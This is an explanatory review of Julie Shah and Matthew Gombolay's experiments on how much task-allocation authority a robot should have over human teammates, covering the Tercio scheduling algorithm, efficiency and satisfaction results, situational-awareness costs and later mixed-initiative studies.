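# Julie Shah and Matthew Gombolay on how much scheduling authority robots should have over human co-workers

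## What did Shah and Gombolay ask, and how can a robot schedule a team?

Julie Shah and Matthew Gombolay are roboticists who studied how much say a robot should have over the work of the people beside it. In experiments at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Gombolay was Shah's doctoral student, they let a robot assign all, some or none of the jobs in a small team of humans and robots. They measured how fast the team worked and how the people felt about the arrangement. They also built software that learns to schedule from experts' decisions.

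Shah worked on robots for aircraft manufacturing at Boeing before she joined the MIT faculty, according to the MIT Industrial Performance Center's *Julie Shah* page, and she leads MIT's Interactive Robotics Group. MIT AeroAstro's *Faculty* page lists her as H.N. Slater Professor in Aeronautics and Astronautics. Gombolay earned his doctorate in 2017 and is now Associate Professor of Interactive Computing at the Georgia Institute of Technology, according to Georgia Tech's *Matthew Gombolay* page.

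Shah and Gombolay use "scheduling" to mean deciding which members of a team do which jobs, when, where and how. Slow scheduling is expensive in a factory. Gombolay's doctoral thesis, *Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling* (2017), gives the example of a BMW plant in South Carolina that makes roughly one car a minute, about 80% of them customised. If a part for one car is missing, every car on the line waits. Gombolay puts the cost of each minute of rescheduling at tens of thousands of dollars at the plant and more than $100,000 at Boeing. Those figures are the sales value of a minute's output, so they overstate the loss wherever a plant can catch up later. Even so, delays are expensive enough that a manufacturer would want software that can redo the whole plan in seconds.

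Such software exists, but it was unclear how workers would respond to it. Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015), in *Decision-making authority, team efficiency and human worker satisfaction in mixed human–robot teams*, considered two opposing expectations. People draw identity and security from their jobs, and many are used to making their own decisions, so a worker who takes orders from an algorithm may feel devalued. A factory that gains speed at first may then lose it as its workers turn away from the system. But scheduling is a chore, and workers may be glad to be rid of it, especially if their own attempts slow the team down.

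Shah and Gombolay expected people to prefer a middle way, in which they choose their own tasks and leave the rest to the robot. They were less clear about which extreme people would like least. In the formal hypothesis, having no control ranks last, but in the explanation under it, full responsibility for the schedule is the least desirable. The data did not support either ranking.

Some companies had already handed scheduling decisions to machines. Kiva Systems, now Amazon Robotics, built warehouse robots that bring goods to packers so that no packer stands idle, and Gombolay and colleagues cite a CNN report that this made the work more pleasant. That is thin evidence about authority, since workers may like being spared the fetching and carrying without liking to take orders from a robot. Gombolay and Shah (2014), in *Challenges in Collaborative Scheduling of Human-Robot Teams*, worried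 that devalued workers might resist the technology altogether. Another reason they gave for keeping people involved is that people often plan from experience that would take a long time to explain to a machine.

### A factory made of Lego

Scheduling a team involves task allocation, which is deciding which team member does which task, and then sequencing, which is deciding the order and timing of the tasks. Scheduling authority is the right to make either decision for the team.

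Both decisions must respect limits on time and space. Gombolay, Wilcox and Shah (2013) give examples in *Fast Scheduling of Multi-Robot Teams with Temporospatial Constraints*. A first coat of paint must dry for 30 minutes before the second goes on, which is a minimum wait. A crew must use up sealant within half an hour of opening the container, which is a deadline. Robots may have to stay four metres away from everybody else, so one agent's position restricts where the others can work.

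The laboratory experiments put limits like these into one room. A team of three assembled a Lego model from eight part kits, and each kit meant two jobs, or subtasks: fetching it and building it. To fetch a kit, a team member went to the station where it lay, checked that all the parts were there and carried it to the building area. The participant could fetch and build. So could a human assistant, played by one of the experimenters, who worked at a nearly constant speed and gave no help with the scheduling. The third member was a PR2, a wheeled research robot from the company Willow Garage, which could only fetch. Gombolay and colleagues call it the co-leader, because it shared the scheduling with the participant. (In one experiment a human co-leader took its place.)

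The rules of the room made the planning awkward:

- There were two fetching stations, with four kits at each, and only one agent could use a station at a time. Three agents could fetch, so they had to take turns.
- There were also two building stations. Only two agents could build, so nobody had to queue there.
- The team had ten minutes to finish a kit, counted from the moment somebody began to fetch it. In a real factory, parts that stay away from their place for too long bring work in that area to a halt.
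- For one pair of kits the order was fixed: the team had to finish building one before anybody could start fetching the other.

The robot took 120 seconds over every fetch, much longer than an average person, which the experimenters explained to participants as an extra audit of the kits. They timed each participant on every kit in a training round and gave anyone who then had to allocate work the expected times for all three team members, so people and software planned from the same numbers. This favoured the software, because those numbers covered nearly everything there was to know about the job and a foreman's unwritten knowledge could add little.

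The experiments compared three levels of control. Under manual control, the participant wrote down who would do each of the sixteen subtasks. Under semi-autonomous control, the participant picked only their own subtasks, and the robot divided the rest between itself and the assistant. Under autonomous control, the robot allocated all the subtasks.

The robot did the sequencing in all three conditions, so even participants with "manual" control never chose which task came first or when anyone should start. Gombolay and colleagues designed the experiment this way to isolate the effect of allocation, and left authority over sequencing to later experiments. The label "manual" therefore overstates how much control participants had.

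### Why the best schedule is hard to find

The work on eight Lego kits can be allocated in about 1.7 million ways. Each of the eight fetches can go to any of three agents and each of the eight builds to either of two, which makes 3⁸ × 2⁸ possible allocations. A ninth kit raises the number to about 10 million. Each allocation also allows many orders of work, some of which miss a deadline or put two agents at one station.

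In *Computational design of mixed-initiative human–robot teaming that considers human factors*, Gombolay, Bair and colleagues (2017) write the problem as a long list of yes-or-no choices about whether a given agent does a given subtask and whether one subtask comes before another. Every added choice can double the number of combinations. Clever methods can skip most of them, but scheduling with hard deadlines and minimum waits is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that always finds the best schedule without the risk that its running time will grow explosively as tasks are added. In the 2013 tests by Gombolay and colleagues, a standard exact solver handled about a dozen tasks before it ran out of time.

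### How Tercio builds a schedule

The robot in the experiments used Tercio, the algorithm from that 2013 paper. Tercio gives up the guarantee of the best schedule to gain speed, which it does by splitting the problem. It allocates the tasks, then sequences them, and then tries again with a different allocation.

The allocation step looks for the fairest split of working time. In the form that Gombolay and colleagues print in 2017, the rule is

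$$A^{*} = \min_{A}\ \max_{a}\ \sum_{\tau} A^{a}_{\tau}\, C^{a}_{\tau}$$

Here *C* is the time that agent *a* is expected to need for subtask *τ*, and *A* is 1 if that agent gets the subtask and 0 if not. The sum is one agent's total load in minutes. The "max" gives the heaviest load on any agent, and the "min" gives the allocation, *A\**, that makes this load as small as possible.

A small example shows the rule at work. Worker A needs 4, 3 and 5 minutes for tasks 1, 2 and 3, and worker B needs 6, 2 and 4. There are eight ways to share the tasks out:

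| A does | B does | A's load (min) | B's load (min) | Heaviest load (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 1, 2 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| 2, 3 | 1 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| 1, 3 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| 2 | 1, 3 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| 1, 2, 3 | none | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| none | 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

Tercio would give A task 1 and B the other two, for a heaviest load of 6 minutes.

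The 2015 paper prints the formula the other way round, as max-min, and both papers describe it in words as making the smallest load as large as possible. This must be a mistake, since the 2013 paper's formula minimises the largest load, as does the objective the 2015 paper states for the Lego task. Programming the max-min version would change the answer, because it would pick the third row, where the lighter load is 6 minutes and A works for 8.

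The sequencing step takes the allocation as given and simulates the work over time. At each time step, the program lists the subtasks that could start and sorts them by priority. It favours subtasks for agents who have few others open to them, then those that other agents are waiting for, then those at the most contested workstations, and finally those near the agent's current location. The last rule is meant to help the human workers, because Gombolay and colleagues had noticed that robots which often rush across the floor distract the people working next to them.

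Before the program commits to a subtask, it runs a schedulability test, a quick calculation of whether starting the subtask now would make the team miss a later deadline. Suppose somebody starts fetching a kit at minute 0 and delivers it at minute 3, and the build will take 4 minutes. The ten-minute limit leaves the builder 3 minutes to spare. A two-minute job fits into that gap but a five-minute job does not, so the sequencer skips the longer job and tries the next one on the list. The 2013 paper calls this the Russian Dolls test because each commitment has to nest inside the slack that another leaves. The program applies the same test to workstations as to workers.

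Tercio may need more than one round because the allocation step counts only working time and ignores waiting. Suppose tasks 2 and 3 in the example both need a part that task 1 produces. B then waits 4 minutes while A does task 1, and finishes at minute 10. The next-best allocation gives A tasks 1 and 2 and B task 3. Its heaviest load is higher, at 7 minutes, but the team finishes at minute 8. Tercio finds such allocations by ruling out those it has already tried, solving for the best of the rest and sequencing again.

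The original algorithm stops once the makespan, the time from the start of the first task to the end of the last, falls below a limit the user sets, such as one shift. For the Lego team, the researchers had it run 25 rounds and keep the best schedule. According to their 2017 account, each round takes about a third of a second, so the whole search takes roughly eight seconds.

Gombolay and colleagues tested Tercio on random problems modelled on aircraft construction, with four agents and few enough tasks for an exact solver to find the optimum. Tercio's makespans averaged less than 10% longer than the optimum. It scheduled 10 agents and 500 tasks in under 20 seconds on average, but nobody could compute the optimum at that size, so applying the 10% figure to large factories is an extrapolation. Tercio can also fail to find a workable schedule when one exists, though neither limitation matters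 much for sixteen Lego subtasks.

The finished schedule is a set of ordering rules with flexible time windows, so it still works if a participant is faster or slower than in training. The researchers allowed for participants to become up to 25% faster with practice, so that they would not have to wait idly between subtasks. During the work, Tercio sent each team member a short text message when the next subtask could begin, and the team member confirmed each start and finish.

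The researchers produced the three levels of control by changing only the allocation step. Under manual control, they entered the participant's whole list as fixed, and Tercio only sequenced it. Under semi-autonomous control, they fixed the participant's own subtasks and let Tercio search over allocations of the rest. Under autonomous control, Tercio searched over all allocations, including any the participant might have chosen. The design therefore gives the robot some advantage in theory, because a perfect optimiser never does worse with more options. The experiment was needed to find out how large that advantage would be with real people carrying parts around a room, and whether those people would resent it.

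## Do teams work faster, and are people more satisfied, when the robot assigns the work?

In the first experiment, teams finished fastest when the robot assigned all the work, and most participants liked that arrangement best. Gombolay and colleagues had expected teams to be faster this way, but not that people would prefer it. They published the results in 2014, and in 2015 they added a second experiment in which a human co-leader took the robot's place.

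For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 24 people aged 20 to 42, by email and with fliers around a university campus. Every participant worked under manual, semi-autonomous and autonomous control. People build Lego faster with practice, so the researchers used all six orders of the three conditions, with four participants in each. They asked participants to keep the combined time for planning and assembly as short as possible, but did not tell them how long they had taken.

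### Most of the time saved was planning time

| Control | Planning (s) | Assembly (s) | Total (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 30 | 520 | 550 |
| Semi-autonomous | 108 | 564 | 672 |
| Manual | 315 | 582 | 897 |

On average, teams under autonomous control finished 347 seconds sooner than teams under manual control. They saved 285 of those seconds in planning, which covers both allocation and sequencing, and only 62 in assembly, measured as the makespan.

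The size of the planning gain depends heavily on how the participants had to plan. They planned only once, on a blank sheet of paper, and Gombolay and colleagues accept that people might get quicker with practice. Participants in the second experiment did the same paper exercise in 220 seconds on average, which alone would cut the gain from 285 seconds to 190. An experienced foreman with a good screen might cut it further. However, the researchers did not count the time an experimenter spent typing each participant's list into the scheduling program, and including it would increase the gain.

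Assembly time is the better test of whether the robot allocated work well. The gain was 11% over manual control and 8% over semi-autonomous control, but the evidence for it is weaker. The printed p-values are 0.02 and 0.01. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the type of control had no effect.) These values fit one-sided tests, which count only differences in the direction the researchers predicted. Two-sided tests give about 0.040 and 0.027. Both are below the usual limit of 0.05, but neither is below the stricter limit of 0.017 that the researchers applied to their questionnaires to allow for making three comparisons. The p < 0.001 in the abstract fits only the planning times.

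Practice affected assembly time about as much as the robot did. The average time fell by 66 seconds, from 585 in participants' first trial to 519 in their third. Balancing the order of the conditions keeps this improvement from biasing the comparison, but the experiment measured beginners who were still improving quickly.

### People preferred to let the robot decide

After each trial, participants rated how much they agreed with 21 statements about the robot and the team, such as "The robot was trustworthy." After all three trials, they rated how willing they would be to work with the robot again under each type of control. They were most willing if the robot allocated all the work, less willing if they shared the allocation with it, and least willing if they had to do it all themselves. All three differences were statistically significant. Participants did not rate shared allocation above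 full allocation by the robot on any statement.

The ratings after each trial are harder to interpret, because the two papers print different p-values for the same 24 people. In 2014, Gombolay and colleagues found that participants rated autonomous control clearly higher than semi-autonomous control on two statements: that they were satisfied with the team's performance, and that the team had worked as fast as possible. In 2015 they listed seven such statements, but one misses their own corrected significance threshold. It is safest to rely on the two statements that appear in both lists, both of which concern performance. Neither paper gives average ratings, so the strength of the preference is unknown.

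Some participants disagreed with the majority. One wrote that there was "something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers." Another expected that resentful workers would waste any time the robot saved. A participant who favoured semi-autonomous control wanted to pick the more enjoyable tasks, even if the team finished slightly later. By contrast, one person found planning for three agents "a headache", and another liked that a team leader's ego could no longer influence the schedule. Several people suggested a mix that the experiment did not include, in which the robot assigns the work but a person who is bored or overwhelmed can override it.

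Gombolay and colleagues concluded that people would rather belong to an efficient team than have a role in scheduling that slows it down. That is plausible, but the experiment cannot establish it, because when the robot took over the allocation, the participant joined a faster team and also avoided about five minutes of tedious paperwork. Either could explain the preference, even if participants did not like robot authority itself.

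The researchers directly tested only one part of the efficiency explanation, and the result did not support it. They expected people to be more satisfied when they waited less, so they compared each participant's ranking of the three conditions with the time that person had spent idle. The correlation was 0.125, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, and it was not statistically significant (p = 0.367). With only 24 participants, the test could have missed a modest link.

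### What changed when the co-leader was human

The second experiment kept the Lego task and the three types of control. To make the comparison fair, the human co-leader did the robot's job at the robot's slow pace. The co-leader also pretended to work out the schedule with pen and paper. An experimenter then ran the scheduling software, Tercio, and the team followed its schedule, believing that a person had planned their work.

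Planning times followed the same pattern as before, at 30, 106 and 220 seconds. Satisfaction depended much less on who allocated the work. Ratings differed significantly across the three conditions for only two statements, the same two about performance. Autonomous control was again rated best, but this time semi-autonomous control was rated worst, even though teams had finished significantly faster under it than under manual control. This fits poorly with the view that people's satisfaction follows the team's speed.

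Participants thought more highly of the human than other participants had thought of the robot. They agreed more strongly that the co-leader liked and appreciated them, that the two of them trusted and respected each other, and that the co-leader was necessary to the work. This is unsurprising, since people have little reason to believe that a PR2 likes them.

Gombolay and colleagues claim that authority over task allocation raised people's opinion of the robot more than it raised their opinion of the human. They report a larger effect for the robot on 16 of 21 statements, many with tiny p-values, but those p-values deserve little trust. For each statement, the researchers took the gap between each participant's highest and lowest rating across the three conditions. They then compared every participant who had worked with the robot with every participant who had worked with the human. With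 24 people in each group, this makes 576 pairs from only 48 people, so a test that treats the pairs as independent greatly overstates the evidence.

The measure also doesn't distinguish between participants whose opinion of the robot rose when it gained authority and those whose opinion fell, so both count equally towards the effect. The first experiment suggests that opinions mostly rose, so the claim may well be right. But the robot also started with lower ratings, which left it more room to improve.

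### How people shared out the work

When participants chose their own tasks under semi-autonomous control, those working with the robot co-leader gave themselves about 12% more work, measured in time, than they received when the robot allocated everything. Those working with the human co-leader gave themselves about 11% less. The difference is large and statistically significant (p = 0.003), although individuals varied a great deal. It nearly disappears under manual control, where participants took on 11% extra work with the robot and 7% extra with the human.

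Gombolay and colleagues suggest that the planning fallacy may be a cause. This is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own tasks will take and to overestimate how long other people need. This explanation does not fit the experiment very well, because participants could see the expected times for every team member. Participants may instead have expected less of a robot than of a person, or found it more natural to leave work to a human colleague. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

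The 2015 paper also claims that participants monopolised the robot by making it fetch kits for them, but the figures given in support are inconsistent. According to the text, the robot fetched more kits for the human assistant than for the participant in 6 of 24 trials under autonomous control, and in 20 of 24 trials in the comparison condition, presumably manual control. If so, participants who were in charge sent the robot to help the assistant, which is the opposite of the paper's claim. Swapping the two figures would make them support the claim, but the paper reports a chi-squared value of 5, whereas these counts give about 16 in either order.

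The 2014 paper does not resolve the problem, because it does not count whom the robot fetched for. It reports how often participants gave themselves work that did not depend on their teammates. Compared with autonomous control, 14 of 24 participants (58.3%) had more such work when they picked only their own tasks, and 9 of 24 (37.5%) had more when they planned for everybody. Gombolay and colleagues suggested from this that people separate themselves from the team when they control only their own part. That is a different idea from monopolising a robot, and with so few participants the evidence for it is only a hint. In the second experiment, the human co-leader fetched more for the assistant in 12 of 24 trials under both manual and autonomous control. The monopolising claim is best left aside until someone corrects the figures.

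### As much autonomy as possible?

Based on both experiments, Gombolay and colleagues advised roboticists in 2015 to give robots as much autonomy as possible in coordinating teams. They argued that this would save time, make people more willing to work with robots and correct people's poor use of a specialised machine. They also suggested that more authority might narrow the gap between how much people value robots and human teammates.

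The researchers also named serious limits. Their participants were students and young professionals who did not risk losing their livelihoods to a robot, and each spent a single 90-minute session on the task. Factory workers might work beside the robot every day for years and develop strong preferences for some jobs over others. The researchers called for a study that follows workers over time and another that recruits people from manufacturing. They also pointed out that the robot's social role changed with its authority. It was more like a tool under manual control, a teammate under semi-autonomous control and a supervisor under autonomous control.

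These limits weaken the advice considerably. A person who will never see the robot again loses little by giving up control for 15 minutes. The experiments support handing a robot a short, fully specified planning chore that nobody wants, but they don't show that workers would be happy to give up decisions about their own jobs permanently.

### Later studies, and workers with something at stake

Researchers have since tried arrangements closer to the blend that some of the Lego participants asked for. In *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* (2026), people assembled tangram figures beside a robot. In one condition, they could step in whenever they liked, and the system chose the robot's next activity to suit the state of the work. In the other, a screen assigned tasks to both the person and the robot.

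*Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production* (2025) describes a related experiment on robot speed, in which 27 people assembled gearboxes with a robot arm in a laboratory at Ruhr University Bochum. For one group, the arm adjusted its speed to how close they were. A second group set the speed with buttons, and a third had a fixed speed. Compared with the fixed-speed group, people who set the speed themselves reported more autonomy but also more demanding work. People with the self-adjusting robot reported more flow, meaning absorption in the task, and had the fastest cycles. Only six people worked with the self-adjusting robot, so this is weak evidence, and the speed settings themselves affected the cycle times. Like the Lego result, though, it suggests that controlling a machine adds a little work.

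Schmidbauer, Zafari and colleagues (2023) came closest to running the factory test that Gombolay and colleagues called for, and found a different result from theirs. For *An Empirical Study on Workers’ Preferences in Human–Robot Task Assignment*, they recruited 25 employees of an Austrian electronics manufacturer, 88% of them from production. The employees worked on one of the company's own assembly processes, which had 18 tasks, 13 of which either the worker or a robot arm could do. In one condition, workers assigned tasks to themselves or the robot by dragging them on a screen. In the other, they received a fixed assignment that gave most of the work to the robot and left them four tasks.

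Of the 25 employees, 18 preferred to assign the tasks themselves. They felt more in control, more competent and more satisfied with the allocation when they did. Most also said that if a robot joined their team, someone involved in production should allocate the tasks. Four gave the robot's lack of production experience as a reason. Employees tended to keep the checking and comparing for themselves and give the handling to the robot, much like the Lego participant who did not want the thinking taken away.

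But the same employees rated their collaboration with the robot better under the fixed assignment. When they chose the tasks, they were no more satisfied with the result, and they made more mistakes that needed somebody to step in.

Schmidbauer and colleagues attribute the contrast with the Lego experiments to their participants' experience of assembly and real interest in their own workplaces. That may be right, but the tasks also differed in ways that would push people towards keeping control. Dragging 13 tasks between two agents is much easier than planning 16 subtasks for three agents on paper, under deadlines. The employees had no target for speed, so bad choices had little consequence for them. And the fixed assignment was not an optimised schedule, so workers who accepted it did not get the main benefit that Tercio offered. In a fair test, industrial workers would have an easy planning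 tool and a good automatic schedule, and could see how much time each takes.

There is also evidence that giving people some choice can make a team faster. *Robots, With Humans in Tow, Are More Productive* (MHL News, 2024) reports on research in warehouse order picking, where teams were 8.3% more productive when people led the robots than when the robots led. So the speed advantage in the Lego room does not carry over to every job.

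The largest effects in favour of algorithms come from a warehouse of the Chinese company Alibaba, where workers collect products from lists. For 15 days, half the workers got their lists from a machine that seemed to use an algorithm, and the other half got theirs from a human distributor. The same rule decided the assignments in both groups. *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* reports that workers who dealt with the machine rated the process about one standard deviation fairer and picked 15.56% to 17.86% more efficiently. The effect lasted beyond the first day, and a second field experiment with other workers gave similar results. According to UCLA Anderson Review, the gains were largest among workers who cared most about fairness.

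The Alibaba study improves on the Lego experiments because its participants were real workers doing their own jobs and it lasted more than two weeks. But neither group in the study chose its own work, so the study compared an algorithm with a human boss. Workers may suspect a boss of favouritism but not an algorithm, which could make the algorithm welcome to people who have never had a say in their assignments. The Austrian employees, who had tried choosing their own work, mostly wanted to keep doing so.

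## What do people lose when the robot assigns the work?

People who leave task allocation to a robot may lose track of what their team is doing. Gombolay and colleagues found signs of this in one of three experiments they published in 2017. The other two examined whether a robot should give people the tasks they like and how busy it should keep them. All three used the Lego task and the PR2 robot from the earlier studies, in which participants had mostly preferred to let the robot decide.

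The concern comes largely from aviation, where Gombolay and colleagues attribute hundreds of deaths to operators of highly automated systems losing situational awareness. Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher, divided situational awareness into three levels: perceiving what is happening, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next. In the Lego room, a participant might see the robot at a fetching station, understand that it is collecting the kit she needs, and expect the station to be free in a minute.

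Awareness matters most when automation breaks down. In earlier experiments by Endsley and David Kaber, people performed better with more automation as long as it worked, but much worse if it failed.

### A test that stops the work

Endsley also devised a test of pilots' awareness, in which the experimenter blanks out the displays during a simulated flight and asks the pilot to recall the aircraft's state. Gombolay and colleagues adapted it for 20 participants, whose average age was 19.5. Each participant worked under only one type of control, and the researchers did not mention the test in advance, so nobody could prepare for it.

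Participants had three minutes to study the finished schedule before work began. After about 200 seconds of work, an experimenter stopped the team and gave the participant a form listing 14 subtasks. For each team member, the participant marked the current subtask, the one just finished, everything done so far and everything still to come. The participant also rated their confidence about each of these.

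The score counts mistakes:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{a}\Big(|R_a \setminus C_a| + |C_a \setminus R_a|\Big)$$

Here *R* is the set of subtasks that the participant names for team member *a*, and *C* is the correct set. The first term counts the wrong subtasks she names and the second counts the correct ones she misses, so a perfect score is 0. Suppose the participant is building kit A, the assistant is fetching kit B and the robot is idle. If she gets her own task right but thinks the assistant is fetching kit E and the robot kit F, she scores 3. Two points are for the assistant, because she named a wrong subtask and missed the correct one, and one is for the robot, because she named a subtask when it had none.

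| Average number of mistakes | Autonomous | Semi-autonomous | Manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current actions | 2.13 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| All past actions | 7.88 | 6.67 | 3.38 |

Participants made the most mistakes under autonomous control on both questions. For current actions, their average of 2.13 amounts to getting roughly one of the three team members wrong. This was statistically significantly worse than under semi-autonomous control (p < 0.014), but not significantly worse than under manual control. For past actions, they did significantly worse under autonomous control than under manual control (p < 0.0158), but not significantly worse than under semi-autonomous control.

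People who shared the allocation knew best what was happening at the moment, but they did almost as badly on past actions as people who had allocated nothing. Awareness therefore did not fall steadily as the robot gained authority. Gombolay and colleagues report no significant differences for the subtask just finished or for future work. The question about future work is the closest to Endsley's level of projection, and three minutes with the schedule may have evened out the answers.

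Participants under manual control were significantly more confident about current and past actions than those in either of the other groups, but the semi-autonomous group made the fewest mistakes about current actions. Making the whole plan may therefore lead people to overestimate how well informed they are.

Each group had only about six to eight people, so a few forgetful participants could have changed the averages considerably. Participants under manual control also spent longer with the plan, because they worked out the allocation before getting the same three minutes to review it as everyone else. Their better memory of past actions may come from this extra time rather than from having authority. If so, a longer briefing might protect awareness while still letting the robot assign the work.

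The experiment also measured what people knew, but did not test whether they could use it. The robot never failed, nobody had to take over, and the session ended with the questionnaire. The questionnaire included questions about who would finish the work if the co-leader dropped out and whether participants felt able to make a new schedule. Those answers would be the closest measure of how ready people were to recover from a failure, but the paper gives no results for them.

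### Favourite tasks or enough to do?

A robot that assigns the work also decides whether people get tasks they enjoy. In the preference experiment, the robot asked 18 participants whether they would rather fetch or build, and 14 chose building. Each participant then worked to three schedules. One contained at most one task of the kind they disliked, one ignored their preference, and one contained at most one task of the kind they liked. The researchers chose schedules that took roughly the same total time, so that the team's speed would not affect the ratings.

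At the end of the study, participants were most willing to work again with a robot that followed their preferences and least willing to work with one that went against them. This is unsurprising, because the researchers described each of these robots outright in the questionnaire and asked about it. The ratings participants gave right after each round are more informative, and they differed much less between the robots. The only difference Gombolay and colleagues report is that participants felt less liked by the robot when it went against their preferences than when it ignored those preferences.

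One possible reason is that the schedules also gave people different amounts of work. Participants received 448 seconds of work when the robot went against their preferences, compared with 373 when it followed them and 345 when it ignored them. Gombolay and colleagues explain that the human assistant built faster than the average participant, so an efficient plan gave participants mostly fetching tasks, which few of them liked. That may explain why the disliked schedule contained more work than the preferred one, but not why the schedule that ignored preferences contained the least.

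People seemed to like having more to do. Ratings rose with the amount of work on 16 of the 21 statements, and four of these correlations were statistically significant, including the one for willingness to work with the robot again. But the correlations were weak, at about 0.3, and the tests appear to treat each person's three ratings as independent. The researchers also found this pattern only after the experiment, so they ran another to test it.

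In the workload experiment, another 18 people each worked to four schedules. Each schedule contained only preferred tasks or only disliked ones, and had either high or low utilisation, meaning the time it kept the participant busy. The high level was the median from ordinary runs of Tercio, and the low level was half that. The researchers again kept the makespans about equal, and did not tell participants that their workload would vary.

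Both factors improved people's opinions of the robot and the team. The paper's text reports significant effects on 12 statements for preference and 10 for utilisation, but its table of p-values shows the reverse. The table is probably right, since it lists every value. It also shows that utilisation, but not preference, affected people's answers to the two statements about trusting the robot. The paper is also inconsistent about the sizes of the three experiments, which one passage gives as 17, 18 and 20 and another as 20, 18 and 18.

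Participants who had both preferred tasks and plenty of work were more convinced that the team had finished as fast as possible, although the team's total time hardly changed. People's impressions of a team's speed are therefore unreliable. The result also adds to the earlier finding that waiting time did not predict satisfaction. Waiting varied by chance in that experiment, but here the researchers deliberately halved people's work.

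Gombolay and colleagues warn that giving people their favourite tasks may do more harm than good if it leaves them with less to do. This is plausible, but they do not report a direct comparison between busy people doing disliked tasks and idle people doing preferred ones. Their "high" utilisation was also an ordinary workload for the Lego task. They acknowledge that a very heavy one might be worse than idleness, and that workers with chronic fatigue may welcome a rest.

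### When the person should keep control

These results led Gombolay and colleagues to qualify their 2015 advice to give robots as much autonomy as possible. They recommended that a person keep primary authority if that person will probably have to step in and change the allocation, or if mistakes caused by poor awareness would be serious. Otherwise, the robot can have primary authority, and the team can work more efficiently. For many jobs between these extremes, they suggested that the person and the robot share the decisions.

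As printed, the rule for giving the robot authority requires only that intervention be unlikely *or* that poor human performance do little harm. This would give the robot authority in some cases that the other rule reserves for the person, such as a job where failures are rare but disastrous. The sensible reading is that both conditions must hold.

The new advice is better than the old because it accounts for what happens when the robot's plan goes wrong, but it rests more on earlier research into automation failures than on the Lego data. The case for sharing is especially weak, because the semi-autonomous group remembered past actions so badly. The advice matters most where robots may be unreliable, and Gombolay and colleagues name new manufacturing applications and field robotics as examples. But it is also hardest to apply there, because nobody yet knows how often a person will have to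 intervene in a new application.

### Can better information restore awareness?

If people lose awareness because they know too little about the robot's decisions, explaining those decisions might help. Gombolay and colleagues at Georgia Tech and MIT Lincoln Laboratory tested this in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022). Forty-eight people watched a human player and a software teammate build a house in the video game Minecraft, and the researchers stopped the game every two minutes to ask the viewers what was going on. Viewers saw either no explanation, a short phrase about what the teammate was doing, or a decision tree, a diagram of the rules it used to choose its actions.

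Explanations did not improve perception, probably because viewers could already see both players' screens. Both kinds of explanation improved comprehension, and the decision tree also helped people predict what the teammate would do.

Better awareness did not reliably make teams faster. In a second experiment, 30 people built the house with the software teammate themselves. The researchers divided them into 13 novices and 17 experts by how quickly they had built it alone. Novices finished sooner with the short phrases than with no explanation, but the decision tree did not speed them up. Experts were slower with explanations than without. Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts already understood their cooperative teammate well enough, so reading about it distracted them. The result gives reason to doubt that more information always helps, although the groups were small and the researchers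 drew the line between them only after seeing the data.

People may also ignore or misunderstand the reasons for their assignments. In the tangram experiment described in *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning*, only 31% of participants could identify what determined the assignments on the screen, 38% said they could not understand them, and 30% had not paid attention. (These figures are approximate, since they cannot be exact shares of 14 people.) When participants chose their own actions and the robot adapted, all of them recognised that their spoken requests influenced it. This comparison favours the freer condition, because people easily notice when a robot does what they have just asked. Participants were also less frustrated and waited less in that condition. One participant preferred to receive assignments, trusting that the robot was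 optimising the work even though they did not know how.

A better display may not solve the problem either. *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (Qu, Fronk and colleagues, 2026) compared augmented-reality glasses, which overlay graphics on the wearer's view, with a phone that gave the same information. Thirty people moved through a cluttered room while a robot dog searched it for places where they were needed. The experimenters stopped them three times to test their awareness.

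The glasses helped people perceive where the robot was and what it was doing, but not understand or predict its movements. This benefit came mainly from one question about the robot's position, which 13 of 15 people with glasses answered correctly, compared with 7 of 15 with phones. The glasses made no significant difference to awareness of hazards such as a toy car crossing the room. Eye tracking suggested this was because people with glasses looked less at the map but shifted that attention to the virtual graphics rather than the room.

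### Who should interrupt whom?

Other researchers have left most decisions with one partner and asked when the other should step in. Natarajan, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation*, studied this with a computer game in which a person steers a robot across a frozen lake. Some squares are slippery and lead to a fall. The person identified these with 90% accuracy in clear areas but only 40% in fog, while the robot had 75% accuracy everywhere, so each sometimes knew better. (Gombolay was again among the researchers.)

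In an initial study of 30 people, the robot could block a move it rated as bad or replace it with its own, with or without an explanation. Teams scored best when the robot replaced the move, but most participants liked that least. Most preferred a robot that blocked the move and explained why. The lake robot overruled a choice people had just made, whereas the Lego robot relieved them of a chore before the work began, which may be why the two results look like opposites.

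Explanations did not significantly raise scores. That is weak evidence that they are useless, because the researchers calculated that their comparison of scores had a statistical power of only 0.37. (Power is the chance that a test will detect an effect of a given size.)

Natarajan and colleagues then built a robot that adapts to each person. It starts with a range of guesses about how likely the person is to accept an intervention and updates them after every response. Before acting, it simulates how the game might continue if it did not intervene, blocked the move or took over, and picks the option with the best expected score. With 28 new participants, this robot outscored one that intervened by a fixed rule, and 68% of those analysed liked it best. The experiment suggests that a robot can both perform well and be well liked, although each person played only two rounds with each robot.

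*How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026) similarly reports that, when software helps people solve problems, the way help arrives can affect their experience whether or not it improves the outcome. The paper recommends offering help when the user has become inactive.

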